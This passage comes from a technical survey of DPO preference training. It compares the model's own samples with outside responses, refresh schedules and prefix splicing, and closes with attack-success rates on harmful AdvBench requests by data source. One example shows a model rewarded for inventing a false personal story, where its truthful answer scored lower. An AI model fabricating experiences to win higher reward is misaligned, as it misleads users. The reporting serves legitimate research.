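A last experiment varied how far the data were from the starting policy. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. Pairing responses from step 800 of an online run with responses from step 4,000 gave a clear contrast in quality but did worse than pairing SFT responses with those from step 800. The original dataset was also hard to beat. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the SFT model on all the responses in that dataset, so its pairs were close to on-policy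 at the start.

### Why each round helps the next

Kim and colleagues offer a theory of why resampling works even if the developer does nothing to encourage exploration. At first, a model may rarely give the responses that the ideal policy favours. Training on its samples still moves it somewhat closer to that policy, so the next batch contains more of those responses and the model learns more from it. A model trained only on the first model's samples doesn't get this benefit.

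The theory covers policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi$ a fixed list of numerical features of the response, such as its length, and $\theta$ the weights that training adjusts. Let $r_k$ be an upper bound on the distance between the weights after $k$ rounds and the ideal weights. Each round uses $n$ new pairs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kim and colleagues prove that

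$$r_{k+1}^2\;\approx\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage that a policy within distance $r$ of the ideal one can have. It is never more than $e^{2r}$. The table shows what happens with 1,000 pairs per round if the starting distance is 3, coverage equals this limit and all constants are 1.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage (lower is better) | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
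| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 0.034 |

If all 3,000 pairs came from the starting model, the corresponding error would be 0.37. Reducing it to 0.034 would take about 358,000 pairs from that model. Further online rounds would help little, because label noise leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03, even when coverage is perfect.

The batches also have to be large enough. With 40 pairs per round, the bound after the first round would be 3.2, which is worse than the starting distance, so the theory no longer guarantees progress. Above the threshold, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches the noise floor. If $R$ is the largest possible starting distance and $\varepsilon$ the error a developer will accept, the total number of pairs grows as follows:

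- Offline: $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$.
- Online: the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$.

Poor coverage therefore still increases the amount of data needed at the start, but in online training it no longer adds to the data needed for each further gain in precision. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may benefit from large batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

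These results assume that the ideal policy has the form above, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss. They also assume that the ideal policy's responses vary in every feature, and that coverage worsens smoothly with distance. In practice, language models learn their own features, and a developer who pairs the best and worst responses by score removes the label noise that Bradley-Terry requires. The theory gives a plausible mechanism, but a developer cannot use its formulas to work out how many pairs to collect.

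Kim and colleagues keep the original SFT model as the reference throughout. If they used the latest policy as the reference in each round, each round would apply the full reward again. After $K$ rounds, the target would be the same as for a beta $K$ times smaller, and with enough rounds the policy would give only the highest-reward response.

They also propose a sampler that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which is chosen before training using optimal experimental design. This technique selects measurements that make the least certain prediction as certain as possible. For example, to estimate the slope of a line, it would measure at both ends instead of repeatedly in the middle. The number of pairs needed then depends on the number of features instead of on coverage. This would be difficult for a language model,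 because the sampler has to find a suitable distribution over responses for every prompt. The main experiments use ordinary on-policy DPO instead.

In one of these, a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts. Its win rate kept rising over five rounds of new samples. When the model instead made five passes over the first batch, its win rate improved little after the first pass and then fell somewhat. The results are averages of five runs. Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

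| Training data | Round or pass | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 32.0 |
| First batch only | 3 | 41.3 |
| New batch each round | 1 | 39.8 |
| New batch each round | 2 | 43.2 |
| New batch each round | 3 | 45.4 |

New samples raised the model 5.6 points above its first-round result, whereas two more passes over the old samples left it only 1.5 points above. But by the end, the online runs had also used three times as many distinct responses as the offline run, or five times as many in the summarisation test. Neither experiment included an offline run with as many distinct responses from the starting model, so some of the gain may come from avoiding repetition.

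Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, a related method that fits reward gaps directly and updates its reference each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version corrected for the changing reference was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The pattern matches their warning about resetting the reference, but the differences are small.

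### Choosing which responses to draw

Shi and colleagues compared samplers with equal computation. Each method generated new responses in each of three rounds, and ordinary DPO drew its responses from the reference model. This makes the comparison a better test of how the source of the samples affects the results.

Their own sampler, DPO-Mix-P, is the practical version of their mixture of ordinary and reward-tilted pairs, with the policy's implicit reward in place of the true one. Some pairs consist of two ordinary draws from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from each of two altered policies:

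$$\pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{-1/2},$$

each rescaled to add up to one. If training has made the odds of one response over another four times as high, the first altered policy doubles them again and the second halves them. The pair therefore compares a response from further along the direction of training with one from further back. In practice, Shi and colleagues approximate the two policies by combining the current and reference models' logits at each token, so these draws require running both models.

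In their simplified theory, the error of DPO-Mix-P after $T$ steps is at most $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$. After four steps, this bound is about 0.0006, compared with 0.12 for uniform sampling. The advantage is much smaller in the language model experiments. The table gives win rates against the reference model after three rounds, with the standard deviation over three runs. The hybrid method draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference.

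| Sampler | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model (ordinary DPO) | 73.3 (0.5) | 79.0 (0.9) |
| Current policy (on-policy DPO) | 78.3 (0.2) | 83.5 (0.9) |
| Hybrid | 78.7 (0.2) | 82.1 (1.3) |
| DPO-Mix-P | 80.7 (0.8) | 84.4 (1.7) |

On Safe-RLHF, the gain over ordinary DPO is 7.4 points, of which 5.0 come from switching to the current policy and 2.4 from the special sampler. On Iterative-Prompt, a set of general instructions, the sampler adds only 0.9 points, which is within the noise. The Iterative-Prompt runs also used only the altered policies, without the ordinary pairs that the theory requires, so they do not test the full mixture. Shi and colleagues scored the results with the same reward model that labelled the training pairs and did not run outside benchmarks.

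### How often to refresh the samples

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the refresh rate, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations and a reward model that picked the best and worst responses. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests, length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which is a set of difficult user prompts. The last row shows reinforcement learning with GRPO.

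| Method | Steps between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
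| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the generator's weights every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. With 64 problems per step, the generator could answer 6,400 problems before it needed new weights. In chat, refreshing every 5 steps matched online DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Refreshing every 10 steps was enough on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.4 points. That gap shrank to 1.7 points when GPT-4 Preview was the judge, so it is unclear how much performance dropped.

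Two differences between the tasks may explain why chat needed more frequent updates. Chat training used a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which let the policy move further from its reference. It also had so few prompts that 100 steps would have gone through all of them about three times. The same number of steps can therefore change one policy much more than another, which makes the number of steps an imperfect measure of staleness.

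The mathematics runs also updated the reference whenever they updated the generator, which Kim and colleagues advise against. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in online mathematics training, the answers became extremely short and accuracy fell. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' warning, which concerns many rounds that each reach the optimum, whereas the mathematics runs took at most 100 steps between updates. But updating the reference means the KL penalty no longer limits the model's total distance from the original.

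Frequent refreshing also had side effects. In mathematics, the generator's next-token choices became much less varied in every online and semi-online run. In chat, responses grew longer during training because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher. To limit this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose the final checkpoint by a length-adjusted reward.

Other fields have since adopted semi-online DPO. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) cites these results as its reason for using the method to design protein sequences. It draws training samples at a higher temperature than in testing to make them more varied. *SVSR* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to train models that reason about images. At scheduled intervals, the current model generates several solutions, a stronger model picks the pairs, and a filter removes unclear pairs.

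Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO usually need extra corrections to learn from samples this old. They often weight each sample by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the policy that generated it. As the samples age, a few of these weights become very large and dominate the update. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the learning rate when this happens and subtracts a baseline chosen to reduce the remaining noise. Training stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old. On a long tool-use task, the method matched fully synchronised training and ran 2.5 times as fast. DPO has no such weights, so stale samples cannot destabilise it in this way, though they can still train the policy on responses it no longer gives.

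## Combining the model's own samples with outside samples

Fresh samples from the policy keep the training data close to its distribution, but they can be no better than what the policy can write. A stronger model may give answers the policy would almost never produce, and a group of models usually gives a wider range of answers than one model. However, outside answers are further from the policy's distribution. DPO may learn to identify which model wrote a response instead of which response is better, and lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already unlikely under the policy can cause the squeezing effect.

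Developers can combine the sources in four ways:

- pool pairs from each source, so that both responses in a pair come from the same source;
- form cross-source pairs, with one of the model's own samples and one outside response;
- train on one source first and on the other afterwards;
- splice the sources within a single response, so that one model starts it and another finishes it.

Mixing sources sacrifices little coverage. For any response, an equal mixture of two sources has at most double the coverage ratio of whichever source covers that response better. In the earlier sky analogy, the ratio was 3 for one sampler and 1,000 for the other. If the first were an outside model and the second were the policy, an equal mixture would have a ratio of about 6. It would also cover answers that only the policy tends to give.

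### Pooling pairs from each source

In the simplest version of pooling, which Li and Khashabi call SIMPLEMIX, half the pairs contain two of the model's own samples and half contain two outside responses. They compared this with training on either source alone, keeping the number of pairs, the settings and the reward model used for labelling the same. The outside responses in UltraFeedback come from 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. Those in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, come from Nvidia's own models, the open model Mixtral and human annotators. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two starting models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Tulu 3 SFT model.

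| Training pairs | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.4 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Outside | 27.9 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Own | 27.3 | 25.1 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Half of each | 29.4 | 29.1 | 20.6 | 21.1 |

Training on the model's own pairs and training on outside pairs gave results within one point of each other in every column, but training on a mixture beat the better of the two by 1.5 to 5.9 points. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 6.03 points over training on a single source, but its results give that figure only for Tulu, and the average for Llama is 3.0. The mixture also beat two methods that are more elaborate: HyPO, which uses DPO on outside pairs and adds a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, and DPO-Mix-P, the sampler from Shi and colleagues. Its average lead over them was about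 3 points for Tulu and 1.8 for Llama.

To find out why the mixture helps, Li and Khashabi had GPT-4o-mini sort the AlpacaEval 2 prompts into 16 categories and reported results for four. Llama did better when trained on its own samples than on outside ones by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding. Training on outside samples was better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. The advantage on mathematics and coding did not grow with the length of the answers, so length is unlikely to explain it. Training on the mixture gave balanced performance across the two kinds of task.

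They conclude that a model's own samples suit tasks with a verifiable answer and outside samples suit open-ended tasks, where people can prefer quite different responses. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 805 prompts are split into 16 categories, about 50 per category on average, and a win rate near 30% on 50 prompts has a standard error of roughly 6 points. An AI judge also compared the answers to the mathematics and coding prompts without an answer key or running the code. The paper's other eight benchmarks have fixed answers or checkable instructions, but none is a dedicated mathematics or coding test.

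The mixture might instead work because it adds variety. Li and Khashabi tried to get the same benefit from Llama alone by sampling at higher temperatures, which makes the model's word choices more random, and by asking it for answers unlike its previous ones.

| Source of the pairs | Average reward | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 1 | −9.4 | 26.9 |
| Llama, temperature 2 | −10.6 | 26.8 |
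| Llama, temperature 3 | −10.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama, asked for different answers | −10.8 | 21.4 |
| Half own, half outside | −3.4 | 29.4 |

Making Llama's samples more varied lowered their quality and did not help. But the mixture had much higher rewards than any of Llama's samples, so this test cannot separate the effects of variety and quality.

A further experiment suggests that quality matters. Li and Khashabi trained Llama on between 10% and 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs, chosen by one of four criteria: the highest total reward, the highest probability under the SFT model, the widest reward gap, or the least similarity between the two responses. Choosing by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. The probability criterion was not a clean test of closeness to the policy, because it sums log-probabilities over all tokens and so penalises long responses. The mixture improved further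 when they kept only the 40% of outside pairs with the highest rewards and added an equal number of the model's own pairs.

An equal split between the model's own samples and outside samples did best for both starting models on UltraFeedback. A much smaller share of the model's own samples may be enough to improve results. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, using 10% on-policy data reportedly raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. The gain was small when the chosen responses were poor, and scores on some other benchmarks fell.

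### Cross-source pairs

Pooling never pairs the policy's answer with an outside one. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such direct comparisons are more useful. They started from the same Tulu 3 SFT model and collected eight responses to each prompt, four from that model and four from a set of 16 other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9. They then trained on 30,000 pairs built in different ways, with four pairs per prompt and the same distribution of score gaps each time.

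Cross-source pairs gave the best average over six benchmarks, 1.4 points above pairs of outside responses and 2.6 above pairs of the model's own samples. The order was the same when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the scoring. Because the score gaps were matched, larger quality differences within cross-source pairs can't explain the result, but differences in the quality of the chosen responses could. In the same paper, with score gaps held equal, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average.

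Mixing also helped less once the data were good. When He and colleagues applied their recommendations one at a time to 14,000 pairs, requiring higher scores raised the average by 1.4 points, and the later switch to cross-source pairs raised it by 0.7.

In these cross-source pairs, the chosen response could come from either source. He and colleagues also built pairs in which the chosen response always came from the same source. The table includes Arena-Hard; WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users; and LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions with verifiable answers.

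| Cross-source pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either source chosen | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Own sample always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Outside response always chosen | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

When the outside response was always the chosen one, DPO left the model slightly worse than before, although the overall proportions of its own and outside text had not changed. He and colleagues suggest that the model learns surface patterns that identify the writer. This fits the authorship term in the implicit reward. If outside responses win 70% of cross-source pairs, a policy that learned only who wrote each response would reach an implicit reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. If they win every time, the gap has no finite optimum. In the successful version, who wrote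 a response was a poor predictor of its label, because the Tulu model's responses scored 6.7 on average and those of the 16 outside models scored 6.5.

The size of the score gap may also have contributed. He and colleagues built the fixed-role pairs by combining high-scoring responses from one source with low-scoring responses from the other. In a separate test, they found that score gaps of 4 or more led to an Arena-Hard result 11.8 points lower than gaps of 2 or 3 did. An effect of that size could explain all of the 7.1-point Arena-Hard loss when the model's own sample was always the chosen response, but not all of the 18.8-point loss when the outside sample was.

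Fixed roles may also explain why cross-source pairs lowered one of the mathematics scores in *3D-Properties*, where the source of a response always determined its label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *InCo-DPO*. They always labelled a strong model's response as preferred over the policy's own, and dropped the pairs in which the strong model's response had the lower reward, so every remaining label agreed with the reward model. Training on these pairs was still worse than training on the policy's own samples. They attribute this to losing the cases where the policy had written the better answer. Including those cases, labelled correctly, would also have meant that the source of a response no longer determined its label.

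However, Pan and colleagues got good results with fixed roles when outside samples were always the chosen responses and the current policy kept generating new rejected ones. The new samples stop the policy from moving ever further from its own style. A fixed dataset lacks this safeguard, so developers who use one need some pairs where the outside sample is chosen and some where the model's own sample is.

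### One source after the other

A developer who trains in several rounds can start with outside pairs, which require no sampling, and switch to the model's own samples later. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested every order of two rounds on three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through RLHF at Meta. The SFT version of Zephyr (a 7-billion-parameter chat model based on Mistral) and their version of Phi-2 (a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model) had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

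The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback, and each of the model's own pairs consisted of two samples from the current policy for one of the same prompts. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table shows how much each kind of pair changed the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, depending on what the model had already trained on. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses in direct comparisons with the outside ones before the round began.

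| Model | Previous round | Gain from outside pairs | Gain from own pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | none | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Llama-3 | outside | +0.1 | +12.8 | 66% |
| Llama-3 | own | +2.3 | +10.5 | 69% |
| Zephyr | none | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr | outside | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Zephyr | own | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2 | none | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| Phi-2 | outside | +0.5 | −1.1 | 25% |
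| Phi-2 | own | +1.5 | +1.3 | 23% |

The best order differed between models. Llama-3's win rate rose most, from 24.6% to 44.5%, when both rounds used its own samples. Zephyr's rose most, from 8.1% to 33.3%, with outside pairs first and its own second, and no other order took it above 24%. Phi-2's results are too close to rank. A win rate near 5% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so even the 1.6-point fall with its own samples is weak evidence of harm.

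### Two stages and a test for the boundary

To explain the pattern, Sun and colleagues propose the "alignment stage assumption". In the first stage, preference injection, a model has learned little about which responses people prefer and rarely generates good ones, so it needs diverse pairs that cover a wide range of responses. In the second stage, preference fine-tuning, the model already generates fairly good responses and needs high-quality pairs to improve them. Sun and colleagues place Llama-3 in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 in the first throughout, and Zephyr in the first until it has trained on outside pairs.

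They tested this on Zephyr with a third set of pairs, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, like those from UltraFeedback, but of higher quality. In a length-controlled comparison, GPT-4 preferred a random Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time. The Llama-3 pairs were also less diverse, because a single model wrote them all.

| Source of the pairs | Gain in the first round | Gain after a round of outside pairs |
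|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (diverse) | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3 (high quality) | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The Llama-3 pairs behaved much like Zephyr's own samples in the first round, even though they came from a different and better model. This is good evidence that the UltraFeedback pairs were useful for some reason other than being off-policy, but weaker evidence that the reason was their diversity. Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which indicates how easily a model can separate the two, not how varied the responses are across the dataset. UltraFeedback pairs usually come from two different models, so the two responses may simply differ more clearly than two samples from the same model.

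Answer length is another possible explanation. Zephyr's answers were very short at first. Training on the UltraFeedback pairs more than doubled their average length, while training on its own samples increased it by about half. Length control may not remove this effect, because a longer answer can also be more complete and therefore better. Repetition may also affect the results in the second column, because the second round of UltraFeedback training appears to have reused the pairs from the first.

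Sun and colleagues also offer a test of which stage a model is in:

1. For each of 2,000 prompts, take two responses from the current policy and two from the outside dataset.
2. Have a preference model compare each own response with each outside one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. If the outside responses win more often, train on outside pairs. Otherwise, train on the policy's own samples.

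The test takes about 3% of the computation of one training epoch. It picked the better source in eight of the nine cases in the first table. The paper's text defines the test's score as the share won by outside responses, but only the opposite definition fits the paper's algorithm and conclusions. The test also picked outside pairs for two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. These pairs did better than the models' own samples in all six comparisons, though several differences were under one point.

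The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses 58% of the time, yet outside pairs gave the larger gain. Sun and colleagues attribute this to response quality, because Zephyr's responses won only 46% of the time in a comparison that used the AlpacaEval recipe. Which responses were rated better therefore depended on the judge, and a developer would have to choose a judge before knowing which one was right.

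The test measures which source writes better responses, but according to the theory, models in the first stage need diversity more than quality. Llama-3's responses would almost certainly have beaten Zephyr's own at the start, so the test would have favoured them, but the two sources gave practically the same gain. The mathematical argument for the test also has a gap, because it treats two sets of preferences as identical if they favour the same response in every pair, even though one could favour it 60% of the time and the other 90%.

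The order can also affect stability. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, an older loss that also contrasts chosen and rejected responses, Llama-3 reached 28.9% after training on outside pairs, then collapsed to 12.7% after training on its own samples, even though the test had indicated using its own samples. With DPO, the same sequence reached 40.6%.

### Splicing sources within one response

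The fourth method makes the mixture much finer. Wang and colleagues let a stronger model write only the first few words of each response, on the theory that a good start leads to a better answer. In a sample of Llama-3's responses, the reward for the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the reward for the whole response. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which makes the correlation look stronger than it is. The procedure is as follows:

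1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large Alibaba model, starts a response to the prompt. The developer keeps its first 2, 4 or 8 tokens.
2. The policy continues from there to the end, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.8.
3. After five such responses, a reward model picks the best and the worst for DPO.

To measure how far the resulting text lies from the policy, Wang and colleagues use a consistency weight from earlier work:

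$$w=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_t}{q_t}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t$ is the probability the policy gives to the token at position $t$. The denominator $q_t$ is the average probability the policy gives to a token it draws itself at that position, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. Text that looks like the policy's own output therefore has a weight near 1. The table compares the data and results for two models on UltraFeedback prompts, with scores in percent.

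| Starting model | Source of the responses | Reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | itself | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | spliced | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | itself | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | spliced | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 | 37.9 |

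For Gemma, splicing in four tokens from Qwen closed most of the gap in reward, and the resulting text was almost as consistent with the policy as the policy's own samples. For Llama, splicing closed less of the gap and reduced consistency more, but the trained model still scored 2.5 to 2.7 points higher than when trained on its own samples.

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest with prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens. As the prefix grew, consistency declined, while reward rose quickly over the first ten tokens, then slowly, and fell once the prefix passed about 50. Part of the consistency in the table comes from the lower temperature. At 0.8, the temperature used for Gemma's own samples, the spliced responses had a consistency of 0.86, and the model trained on them had a win rate of 70.6%. This is 2.2 points higher than the model trained on its own samples, so temperature alone does not explain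 the gain.

Having the policy rewrite Qwen's complete answer was less effective than splicing. The rewritten responses had rewards as high as Qwen's but a consistency of only 0.68, and DPO on them reached 68.4%, the same as on Gemma's own samples. With a version of DPO that gives less weight to unlikely responses, rewriting reached 75.7% on AlpacaEval 2, although splicing stayed ahead on Arena-Hard. The rewritten responses may therefore have failed to help ordinary DPO because they were far from the policy, not because they were of lower quality.

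Splicing also beat the policy's own samples on two other sets of prompts, by 5.0 and 7.3 points, and when two other models wrote the openings. One of these models was Athene-70B. Training Gemma on Athene's full responses gave a win rate of 57.2%, 11.2 points below training on Gemma's own samples, but when Athene wrote only the openings, the win rate was 70.1%. Two spliced responses per prompt did about as well as five of the policy's own.

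Wang and colleagues searched over four learning rates and three prefix lengths for splicing, their own method, but used another team's published settings for training on the policy's own samples. This extra tuning probably accounts for some of splicing's lead in these comparisons.

Higher reward also did not always mean a better answer. One prompt asked the model to describe an event in which it had made a positive impact on someone's life. Gemma answered truthfully that it was a language model without personal experiences, and the reward model scored this at 0.08. When Qwen supplied the opening "A few years ago", Gemma generated a false story about tutoring a girl in mathematics, which scored 0.23. Both benchmarks in the table use AI judges, so they would not necessarily detect this kind of harm.

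### Multilingual evidence for the model's own samples

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found in *CROCO* that outside responses reduced the benefit of DPO when training models in several languages. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had each model write 64 responses to every prompt. For each preference pair, they chose the response with the highest reward and rejected the one whose reward was closest to two standard deviations below the mean, as Xiao and colleagues had recommended for English. The reward model was trained only on English preferences, but its underlying language model was multilingual.

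They had predicted that closeness to the policy would matter more than the quality of the model that wrote the responses, and they report that the gains required on-policy data. Online preference optimisation, which draws new samples during training, brought no improvement over using samples drawn once in advance.

The gains were modest on tests with fixed answers. After joint training in all seven languages, the average score of EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter European model, changed by between −1.3 and +1.2 points, depending on the language. A 3-billion-parameter model from the Aya family changed by −0.5 to +0.6 points. Open-ended answers improved more clearly. On a multilingual version of Arena-Hard, one AI judge preferred EuroLLM's post-DPO answers to its earlier ones in 54% to 58% of cases, and Aya's in 56% to 66%. A second judge also preferred EuroLLM's post-DPO answers, but it preferred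 Aya's earlier ones in Danish and English.

Fine-tuning on outside answers worked much worse than DPO on the models' own samples. Fine-tuning EuroLLM on the original dataset's responses, translated into each language, lowered its scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points. Translation errors may explain part of this drop, although the English score also fell by 3.9 points. Fine-tuning EuroLLM on its own highest-reward responses lowered scores far less and sometimes raised them.

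### What else changed with the source

In all of these experiments, changing the source also changed something else about the pairs. "Own" and "outside" pairs meant different things in each:

- Li and Khashabi took the best and worst of several own samples, but for outside pairs they used the two responses already in the dataset, written by older models of very uneven quality.
- He and colleagues matched the score gaps, but compared samples that one model wrote at a high temperature with responses from 16 others.
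- Sun and colleagues paired just two own samples per prompt, without choosing from a larger set.
- Wang and colleagues took the best and worst of five responses from each source, but the outside source was a single model with 72 billion parameters.

The number of samples could have changed some of the rankings. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, using the best and worst of five samples instead of pairing two raised win rates by 0.9 to 13.4 points. Zephyr's first-round deficit of 7 points with its own samples falls within that range, so choosing from more samples might have narrowed or removed it. Selection may also explain why results differ on whether another model's samples work better at this stage. Wang and colleagues found that pairs from Qwen clearly beat the model's own samples for another fine-tuned version of Mistral, while the Llama-3 pairs brought Zephyr no such benefit. Each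 Qwen pair was the best and worst of five samples, whereas each Llama-3 pair came from only two, but Qwen is also a much larger model.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the source of the responses. He et al. compared labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with labels from the Skywork reward model that Li and Khashabi used. Llama's labels led to an average score 1.4 points higher, although Skywork ranked far above Llama on a standard test of reward models. Cross-source pairs had the same 1.4-point advantage over pairs of outside responses.

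The number of pairs is a smaller concern, because the main comparisons kept it roughly equal. But the methods need different amounts of compute. Outside pairs from a public dataset require no sampling, while splicing needs a large model to start every response and the policy to finish it.

The starting model probably explains more of the disagreement than any of these differences. Outside pairs tended to work better for models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, such as Zephyr, Phi-2 and the Tulu model in the *AIR* experiments, while the model's own samples tended to work better for models that a developer had already trained on preferences, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. Li and Khashabi's results do not follow this pattern, but the scores for their two sources differed by less than one point.

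The quality of the outside responses cannot fully explain this divide. Qwen's responses had higher average rewards than Gemma's and Llama-3's, so the test from Sun and colleagues would probably have favoured Qwen's, yet Gemma and Llama-3 both improved more with their own samples. A model with extensive post-training may already write well in its own style, and DPO on another model's pairs can change that style without improving the answers. Splicing avoids much of this problem because the policy still writes nearly all of the text.

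## Effects on safety training

Most experiments so far have measured how helpful a model's answers are. Khaki and colleagues tested RS-DPO only on helpfulness and warn that their results may not carry over to harmlessness. Safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse, and the source of the preference pairs can affect its results much more than it affects scores on general benchmarks.

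### Attack success by source

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. (They are not the team that tested splicing.) They first fine-tuned every model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, built in one of these ways:

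- **Own samples.** A reward model picks the best and worst of several responses by the model itself.
- **Cross-source pairs.** The model's own response is always the rejected one. The chosen response comes from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from SafeRLHF, where people had preferred it.
- **Pools.** A reward model picks the best and worst response from the six models in the study, or from 11 models including GPT-4o and four larger open ones.
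- **Original pairs.** People labelled both responses, which came from versions of Alpaca, an older model.

Each model was tested on the first 100 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harm, and the attack success rate is the percentage rated 5. The last column uses a cruder measure, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

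| Pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Mean | Mean, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 | 86 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 | 77 |
| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 | 85 |
| Pool of 6 | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 | 63 |
| Pool of 11 | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 | 36 |
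| Original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 | 74 |
| Own samples | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 | 54 |

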